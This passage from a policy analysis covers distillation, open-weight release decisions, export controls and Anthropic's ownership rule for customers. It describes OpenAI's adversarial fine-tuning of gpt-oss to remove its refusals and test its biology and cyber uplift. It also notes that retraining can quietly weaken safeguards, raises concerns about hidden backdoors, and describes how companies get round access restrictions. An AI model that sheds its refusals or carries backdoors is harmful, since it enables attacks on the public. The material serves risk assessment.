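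That comparison understates the effect, because developers use distilled answers in the later stages of training, where a small, well-chosen set can matter a lot. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only 10,750 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted with DeepSeek could have been enough to teach a useful skill, but they couldn't have replaced the general knowledge that a model gets from trillions of tokens.

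The agencies also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it understates the full cost of building the model even if DeepSeek distilled nothing.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was too confident when he concluded from the accusations that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". A model trained only to imitate another will probably stay behind it. But a Chinese developer can copy from several American models at once and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. This further training rewards correct answers, even where the American models were wrong.

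A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this, and they have no reason to publish it. The next best evidence will be how the gap between Chinese and American models changes as providers get better at blocking distillation. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, the gap should grow. But a wider gap will be hard to interpret, because the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026 and a shortage of chips would also widen it. For now, the evidence supports the view that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up faster and more cheaply in particular skills, especially coding, but not the claim that they could make little progress without it.

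### Help from the government, and its price

One argument for government help is that the theft of a model could cost the country far more than it costs the developer. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost the developer $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. A security measure that cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points is then worth $100 million to the developer and $1.1 billion to the country as a whole. If the measure costs $500 million, the developer will sensibly refuse to pay for it, even though it is worth more than that to the country.

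Protecting models from rival states takes more than money. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Companies can't do this themselves because they can't threaten a foreign state with retaliation. The group also wants agencies to share classified warnings with developers and to adapt personnel vetting to AI work. It recommends hardware that protects weights even while a model is running, and tamper-resistant modules to store them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach RAND's highest security level.

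Many of these proposals come from a small group. Sella Nevo helped create the RAND scale and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Three of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and would gain if the recommendations became policy. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them, but a government about to spend money on SL5 should get its cost estimates from people who won't be bidding for the work.

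Official involvement does not guarantee good security either. Williams took exploits from a defence contractor for about three years. A developer that relied on government rules and clearances could have the same problem, and might stop looking for thieves among people the government had approved.

Depending on the government for security also gives it power over the company. If the Pentagon had been guarding Anthropic's data centres and granting its staff security clearances when the two disagreed over military use, Anthropic would have relied on the Pentagon for protection during the dispute. Foreign customers, especially governments that American intelligence agencies spy on, might also distrust a model that those agencies help to secure.

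A developer should limit outgoing network traffic, remove model weights from laptops and check who has access to them without waiting for government help. Governments can add what companies lack, such as intelligence warnings, background checks abroad and test attacks by government hackers. The two sides could agree in writing that warnings of an attack will continue during any contract dispute, since the government also loses if a rival steals the weights.

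## Deciding whether to publish the weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, any rival state can download them instead of having to steal them. This hardly matters for most models, because an intelligence service gains little from something such as a small model that sorts invoices. The decision is difficult when a model might help with a serious attack but thousands of legitimate users also want to run it themselves.

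### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are public, an ownership test cannot restrict access, because anyone can download the files without opening an account. The developer also can no longer monitor how the model is used, or recall it if a later test reveals a danger.

A licence for published weights can forbid certain uses, but it may not prevent them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) mention allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. They also cite research showing that someone who retrains a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its refusals without noticing, and that standard tests often miss the change.

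### What to find out first

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so it should test the model without its safeguards and again after extra training in the dangerous skill, which an attacker could also do. It should then compare the further-trained model with models that people can already download. The difference is the release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what was already possible.

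The developer also has to ask what it would gain by delaying publication. By the break-even calculation above, waiting is easier to justify when no one can withdraw the model, provided that the developer uses the time. For example, it could offer hosted access first, watch how people abuse the model, and publish the weights some months later.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI followed much of this procedure before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considers whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the company's High threshold in biology, chemistry or cyber, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

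Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker could not build the model from scratch but had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

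The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, on three of four internal biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. On outside tests run by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The cyber training had little effect. Neither model could break through any of the simulated networks without hints, and the altered model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching published code on his own computer could make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably reveal him.

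OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the same level. This comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave extra training to its own model but not to the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models.

The evidence on the High threshold is weaker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better attacker might have got further. The margin in biology was also thin, since OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. As a safeguard, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Publishing the weights was reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence does not prove that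 a stronger model would pass a similar test.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can each add only a little risk and together raise it to a dangerous level. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on total risk.

The hardest case is a model above the ceiling when an equally dangerous one is already available. Withholding the new model then protects few people. But two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker, because one may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. The developer should have to show that its model is no cheaper to run and no easier to retrain before it uses the comparison to justify publishing the weights.

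### What Meta and the Chinese developers do

On 10 August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside it, arguing that US restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. According to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, he also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, proposed sharing unfinished models with the government, and supported continued controls on chips.

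Zuckerberg's competitive argument is a reason for an American company to publish something, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe to publish. Comparing a model with others is more useful for judging that. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model 35 points on an index of general ability, while Qwen3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, has 38. Muse Spark 1.2, the flagship that Meta kept closed, scores 57. Publishing Muse Glimmer therefore probably adds little risk, although a general index can hide an unusual strength in one dangerous subject.

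The model card that Nvidia hosts lists results on safety, chemistry and biology tests. That is an improvement on Llama 4, which Meta published in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Readers still can't use scores for the released version to answer OpenAI's question about what an attacker could turn it into.

Leading Chinese developers release the weights of models much closer to their best. Moonshot offered Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the joint British and American test, the model helped develop attack code without refusing. Eleven days gives outsiders a chance to test a model before its release becomes permanent, but gives the developer little time to act on what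 they find.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* explains that Chinese law requires developers to show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets the state's content rules before they launch it publicly. A model can pass this check by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be good at breaking into networks.

Publishing weights has also suited Chinese companies commercially. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that it won them trust and users around the world at some cost in revenue. The government has encouraged them. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That support may have limits. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could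 affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules of October 2026 is two trillion parameters.

### How long a restriction protects anyone

If a developer withholds the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, the protection lasts until someone publishes a model with the same ability. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

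These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If the same ratio applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months, which is what CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

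The lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of how long a restriction will be useful. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, we would expect an open model to match its cyber abilities between August and November. Kimi K3's performance in July roughly fits that estimate. On AISI's simulated network attack, it did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but not as well as Mythos Preview. If the test conditions were similar, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on that exercise.

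The protection can end sooner if a rival's closed model catches up. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the success rate Mythos Preview achieved in April on the same exercise. After that, Anthropic's restriction could hold back a determined attacker only if OpenAI's safeguards also held.

The value of four to seven months depends on how much defenders can finish in that time. Suppose a model finds a flaw in 10,000 servers, and every two months their owners repair half of those still vulnerable. After four months 2,500 are still vulnerable, and after seven months about 880. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few extra months can matter a good deal in cybersecurity. The extra months matter less if the developer does nothing to get the flaws repaired, because the same servers will still be vulnerable when an open model catches up.

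A delay of seven months helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment for a new pathogen can take years and most of the work would still be undone. Withholding the weights of a model that could help someone make such a weapon still makes sense as a way to delay the threat, but other measures are needed too, and the government has to use the time to prepare.

Withholding weights still serves a purpose even though the lag is short. The lag exists only because the leading developers keep their best models closed, and it would fall to zero the day one of them published its best model. A restricted model may also be harder to distil, which would slow the development of open models trained on its answers.

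### Who gains from open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 24 July 2026), an industry letter, makes the fullest recent case for publishing weights. Its signatories, who include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, admit that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that customers should not depend on one supplier, and that many outside testers will find more faults than one company's staff.

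The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument that open weights help defenders. Just Security reports that the company first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and got the analysis it needed. This is a single case, and a closed developer could have avoided the problem by arranging access for defenders in advance, but a company without that access has no time to apply for it during an attack.

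Publishing the weights lets customers run a model on their own servers, where nobody else can switch it off. This became a stronger argument for publishing after the Commerce Department's directive made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide in June. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter complained that such unpredictable decisions encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Customers who run their own copy still depend on the developer for the next version, and they have to find and fix faults themselves.

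Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, accepts the letter's points about competition and customer control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions case by case.

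Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free open ones. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and several other signatories rent out computers for running them. OpenAI and Google signed in favour of open weights but keep their own best models closed, so they gave up little by signing.

The argument that publication allows outside scrutiny applies less well to weights than to open-source software. A programmer can read a mail server's source code, find the faulty line and send everyone a correction. No one can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in this way, and Özcan and colleagues point out that most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and often the code. Publication does let independent researchers experiment on a fixed copy and repeat one another's tests, which they can't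 do reliably with a hosted model that changes from week to week. This helps them find dangers, but it doesn't give them a way to correct the copies already in use.

Publishing weights also affects influence abroad. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handle about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who readily switch between models, so its figure overstates China's share of all AI use. But the Qwen figure suggests that much of the world's experimentation starts from Chinese work. If American companies publish nothing comparable, developers will keep building on Chinese models. American companies can compete by publishing models well below the frontier, as Meta is doing,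 while withholding their most dangerous ones.

### Where export controls can still act

A state can't usefully require a licence to export a file that anyone can download, so the US rule on model weights of January 2025 exempted all published weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless a published model had been trained with more. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American control by publishing a larger model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it had much chance to operate.

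Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious, because a state needs large numbers of them to train a successor or serve millions of users.

Chip controls are a poor way to stop someone from running a single copy of a model. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each, plus some working memory. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres applies when Chinese companies can use computing power equal to about 330 advanced chips, which would be enough to run about 20 copies of Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer runs on a laptop, so chip controls won't stop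 people from using it.

A government could instead require a licence before publication, while control is still possible. In the United States, that might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech regardless. A US law would also not bind developers outside the government's reach, such as Moonshot.

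### The dispute over Chinese models in the United States

A government could instead stop its own country's companies from using foreign weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered several ways to do this in 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and pay for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some had left the government by the time Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026.

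Opposition to a ban came quickly. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a letter of 22 July in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies called a ban a "tax on intelligence". Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised the larger companies' letter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided opposing a ban outright but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

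David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. Just Security suspects that Anthropic's call for action against distillation would have the effect of a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic's statement counts against that suspicion, because it says that barring American businesses from using the models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But the "policy interventions" it requested against distillation could take many forms, some of which would hurt its competitors.

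Senator Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, made a narrower proposal on 29 July (Cotton, 2026). The Pentagon already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton wants to extend the ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He worries about hidden backdoors, which an audit may not find, and notes that defence contractors write software with Cursor, a coding tool partly built on the Chinese model Kimi.

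Cotton also cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That looks too high, because in Y Combinator's survey of its founders, a little under half of respondents used open-weight models from any country.

His proposal fits the risk better than a general ban. A backdoor in a weapons contractor's software could do great harm, and the government can set conditions for its own suppliers. A general ban would place the same burden on a shop that uses Qwen to answer customers' questions, and foreign attackers could still use the model. The ban would also be hard to define, because a company could avoid it with a little further training and a new name unless it covered derivatives, and covering every derivative would ban a large share of the models on Hugging Face, including many that Americans had retrained.

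A proposal in Just Security would instead allow a model into the American market if it passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This would treat American and Chinese developers alike and give hosting companies a clear rule. But an attacker could still download a failed model outside the United States. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

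TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) noted that the United States had enacted no general ban on Chinese models by 28 July. In September the administration was reportedly still considering the Entity List and liability for hosting companies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. One of Axios' sources expected a slower approach than a ban, with procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Such pressure can change what companies buy without officials having to publish the evidence or defend the decision in court.

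## Deciding which countries and owners may be customers

A developer that keeps its model weights private can choose its customers, and most developers start by restricting access by country. Customers can get around these restrictions fairly easily, so a company that wants to keep its models from a rival state must check who owns each customer as well as where it is located.

### Country lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the places where it supports its API, but not a list of the countries it refuses. It warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the API, or offer it to others, outside the supported places. The June 2026 list leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

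In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omitted all of these and 13 more countries that OpenAI serves, including Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar and Yemen. Anthropic attributes its exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks in general, so an Ethiopian company cannot tell which risk keeps it out. Both companies serve Vietnam, a one-party state, and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, so neither list simply separates democracies from authoritarian countries.

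Google has a similar list for its Gemini API, which omits mainland China and Hong Kong. Google suggests that developers in unlisted places try Gemini through its cloud platform, so a place's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean that Google refuses to sell there.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and has been more willing than OpenAI to serve China. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reports that when OpenAI began blocking Chinese users of its API in July 2024, Microsoft said it would continue to serve "eligible customers" in China from computers elsewhere. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* quotes a nearly identical statement about Hong Kong. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* reports that Microsoft closed individual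 subscriptions there in October 2024 but kept business customers. These statements are two years old, and Microsoft's terms may have changed since. They still illustrate a general problem for developers. When several companies sell a model, a customer refused by one can buy it from another with looser rules.

### Getting round a list

The easiest way to get around a country list is to use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server in another country so that the developer sees the server's address instead of the user's. Some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. A reseller is more useful to a company that needs thousands of accounts, as the distillation campaigns showed.

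Before September 2025, a large Chinese group did not need either method because it could open an account through a subsidiary in a country on the list. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a growing number of Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore and used them to obtain American technology. These subsidiaries broke no location-based rule because they were in Singapore.

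A list of allowed countries also does little to stop people elsewhere from using a model to work for an excluded government. Mali is not on Anthropic's list, but the consultant who designed Mali's interception platform used Claude.

### Anthropic's ownership rule, clause by clause

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic announced an ownership test in addition to its country list. The rule is two sentences long, and most of its difficulties come from a few words.

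It applies to "companies or organizations", so it does not affect a Chinese citizen who opens a personal account in France. It could cover a university or a charity.

The rule applies to customers whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported place. Anthropic's announcement does not define control, but the control has to come from ownership. The rule would therefore not cover a German parts maker that sells nearly everything it produces to one Chinese carmaker, however much influence that carmaker has.

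The rule applies only if the control comes from a jurisdiction "where our products are not permitted". The owner could be a company, a ministry or a wealthy individual, and the jurisdiction doesn't have to be China or an authoritarian state. Read literally, the rule bars a Kenyan company controlled by an Ethiopian one, although nothing in Anthropic's argument concerns Ethiopia.

The rule applies to companies "regardless of where they operate", so operating from Singapore no longer avoids it. It also covers well-known Western businesses. On a plain reading, it bars Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden but in which the Chinese group Geely owns a large majority. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect.

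Under the second sentence, the ban "includes" entities more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The word "includes" makes majority ownership sufficient for a refusal but not necessary. An owner therefore can't easily evade the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent, but an honest company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder can't tell from the percentage alone whether it is allowed to buy.

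A company's headquarters are a better criterion than its place of incorporation. Many large Chinese technology groups have a parent company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and a rule based on incorporation would miss them.

### Does the argument work?

Anthropic's case for the rule has three premises:

1. China and similar states can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.
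2. A subsidiary abroad cannot reliably refuse to pass on what it has.
3. Access to Claude could help hostile armed forces and intelligence services, or help a competitor train its own models through distillation.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, which is good reason to accept that China can compel its companies. But we can't learn from the law's text how often officials use it, or what happens when they want help from a company abroad, such as one in Stockholm.

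Many states besides China have such powers. American law can require a cloud company to hand over data stored abroad, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The argument therefore also depends on judging that helping the Chinese state would do more harm than helping the American one. Anthropic makes this judgement openly when it says that AI should advance "democratic interests". Many customers in the United States and allied countries will agree, but buyers in India or Brazil may not.

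Passing on access is technically easy, because an employee in Singapore can share an account or send the answers to Beijing. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (Free Press Journal, July 2026) reported allegations that Ant and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Azure, and VPNs. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar account. If the reports are right, companies within large Chinese groups do share access with each other. The reports are much weaker evidence that a company such as Volvo, which has its own managers and engineers in Sweden, would do the same. The rule as announced makes no exception for subsidiaries that can show they are independent.

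Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a wide range of Chinese companies help China's army adopt AI for work that includes designing underwater drones and making decisions in combat. Some Chinese companies would therefore have a military use for a better model, but this does not show that any of them used a subsidiary's Claude account for military work.

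An ownership test would not have stopped the best-documented abuses of Claude by Chinese users, because the GTG-1002 spies and the developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation all hid who they were. A defender of the test can reply that it removes the easy, lawful way to get access. A Chinese group that still wants Claude has to hide something, which leaves traces and gives Anthropic grounds to close the account without proving what the group was doing with it.

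Anthropic also worries that Chinese companies will use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. That is a commercial interest, and under the test above, it counts as a national security risk only if someone can name a defence capability that the competition would weaken.

### The Treasury and Commerce rules

The US Treasury used an ownership test before Anthropic did. It freezes the assets of people and companies on its sanctions list, and it treats any entity in which they hold a combined stake of 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, as if it were also listed.

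The Commerce Department adopted a similar test in September 2025, the same month as Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the department's export controls, calls it the Affiliates Rule. It extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign entity at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. As National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, the rule applies to owners on the Entity List, a list of military end users, and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. It does not apply to US entities, even if a listed foreign company owns them outright.

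Both government rules depend on whether a firm's owners are named offenders, whereas Anthropic's depends on which countries the owners are from. A Singapore firm wholly owned by a Chinese insurer that is on no government list would pass the Treasury and Commerce tests but fail Anthropic's.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and in return China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day the bureau extended it to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. In early December 2026 the rule was still suspended, and it will return automatically in January unless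 the government acts again.

Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, points out that even during the suspension, an exporter would probably break the law by supplying a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent.

A government can give up a security rule in exchange for minerals it needs. This may be sensible, because a shortage of rare earths can also harm its defence. But a company that had relied on the Affiliates Rule to screen its customers would have lost that protection because of a negotiation about something else, whereas Anthropic's own rule did not depend on the truce.

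### Five ownership puzzles

The examples below are invented. In the examples for Anthropic's rule, the owners are companies headquartered in China. In those for the government rules, the owners are also on a US list.

| Ownership of the customer | Anthropic's rule | Treasury and Commerce rules |
|---|---|---|
| A parent owns 60% of a company that owns 60% of the customer | Barred if control passes down the chain | Covered |
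| Two unrelated companies own 30% each | Probably barred, since together they own 60% | Covered |
| One company owns exactly 50% | Depends on who controls the customer | Covered |
| One company owns 10%, with special voting rights that give it a majority of votes | Barred, because ownership gives it control | Not covered automatically |
| The customer has moved its own headquarters from Beijing to Singapore | Depends on who owns and controls it now | Covered only if it is listed itself or has listed majority owners |

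Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of a customer in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The Shanghai company is entitled to only 36 per cent of the German company's profits, but it can normally choose the Singapore company's board, which can choose the German company's board. With five such links, the Shanghai company's share of the profits would be under 8 per cent, but it would still normally control the last company. Kharon explains that the Treasury and Commerce rules deal with this by calculating ownership separately at each level. The Singapore company counts as restricted because the Shanghai company owns at least half of it, and the German company then counts as restricted because the Singapore company owns at least half of it.

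Restarting at each level can be less strict than multiplying. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 30 per cent of the German company directly, and 40 per cent of a Singapore company that owns 60 per cent of the German one. Multiplying gives 30 + (0.40 × 60) = 54 per cent. Under the government method, the Singapore company is not restricted, so only the direct 30 per cent counts. The words "directly or indirectly" in Anthropic's rule fit either method, and Anthropic should say which it uses.

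The two 30 per cent holders together own most of the customer, but if they are competitors they may never vote the same way, and the holder of the other 40 per cent may run the company. Adding their stakes together makes sense only if one government could give both of them the same order. Anthropic's argument about compulsion implies that one could, so it would be odd for Anthropic not to add them.

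The government rules cover an entity at 50 per cent ownership, but Anthropic's fixed threshold begins just above that. The difference matters for joint ventures, because two companies that set one up often take half each. With an even split, Anthropic would have to read the shareholders' agreement to learn who appoints the chief executive and who breaks a tie.

Special voting rights widen the gap between ownership and control. If ten of a company's 100 shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, whoever owns those ten has 10 per cent of the shares but about 53 per cent of the votes. National Law Review notes that the Commerce rule depends only on ownership, so control through votes or board seats does not trigger it, though such control may call for a closer look. Anthropic's control clause covers this case much better.

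A company that has moved its headquarters out of China is the hardest to classify. ByteDance has said that international investors own about 60 per cent of it. If it moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, no Chinese company would own a majority of it, and Anthropic's 50 per cent test would no longer apply. The Chinese government might still have great influence over it through the founders' families, the engineers and the offices that stayed in China. But the control clause also requires ownership, and little of this influence comes from ownership. Anthropic would need to add a test of where a company's managers and staff are to be sure of covering such a company.

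### Checking who owns a customer

Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, according to TRT World. Spending two hours checking who owns each one would take 600,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 330 people. A developer therefore has to decide which customers to examine closely.

An AI developer could reasonably ask every business to declare its headquarters, its ultimate parent and any owner with at least a quarter of the shares or votes. This declaration would be enough for most small accounts. If a customer spends millions of dollars or wants a more dangerous model, the developer could also ask for company registry extracts, a chart of its owners and its shareholders' agreement. The developer should repeat the check when a customer is sold, because the new owner may not be acceptable.

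An AI company can't always find out who owns a customer, because some countries don't publish who owns private companies and a shareholder may hold shares on someone else's behalf. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer has to find out how much. If it can't, it may need a licence before proceeding, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). An AI company has no licensing office to ask. If it refused every customer whose owners it couldn't identify, it would lose many honest private firms. It could instead offer these customers a weaker model or a spending cap until they provide ownership documents.

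Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. The clause ties this duty to the Usage Policy, but the country restrictions are in a separate Supported Regions Policy. A customer could therefore argue that it never agreed to answer questions about its shareholders. Anthropic could prevent this by adding ownership to the clause.

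Monitoring can reveal what a customer did not disclose. A provider should question a company that claims to be in Singapore if its users all work Beijing hours and pay with cards from a Chinese bank. The language of the requests is much weaker evidence, because people also write Chinese in Singapore, Taiwan and Vancouver. Chang reports that Anthropic increased its detection efforts in 2026, and Free Press Journal reports that the company was closing accounts worldwide. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those closures were mistakes.

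A wrongly suspended customer has limited remedies. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes a customer has broken the regional policy, and it accepts no liability for the losses. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore the service once the customer has fixed the problem. If the two sides can't agree within 45 days, either can go to binding arbitration in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. A customer may ask a court for an urgent order before then, but few small companies could afford to.

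Most disputes about ownership depend on documents that a competent reviewer could read in a day. A developer could tell a suspended customer the reason, let it submit records to someone who did not make the original decision, and give it an answer within a week. This would take little effort and would matter a great deal to a company whose software had stopped working. Withholding the reason is justified only when it would reveal a detection method that a real front company could then avoid.

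### What the rule cost, and who followed

Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told the *Financial Times* the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. If that meant $200 million a year, it was about 4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, which the company put at more than $5 billion. The estimate of the loss is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company can check it. It would be too high if some of the barred groups kept paying through other accounts, as the July reports suggest.

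Giving up revenue is some evidence that Anthropic believes its argument, but the company might also accept the loss to gain a reputation in Washington for taking security seriously. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China, told the news agency AFP that the immediate effect might be modest because many Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models.

Cook also said it was the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company, and that others would face questions about whether to do the same. As of July 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only developer with such a restriction, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* restricts access by place and does not mention owners. OpenAI may refuse particular Chinese-owned companies in practice, but it has published no rule that would exclude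 a Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic turns away because of its ownership.

This makes the rule much less effective at denying China a capability, since OpenAI's best models are about as strong as Anthropic's. It has less effect on how well the rule protects Anthropic's own models from distillation. A rule for all American developers would be more effective, but only the government can impose one.

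### Objections to judging customers by their owners

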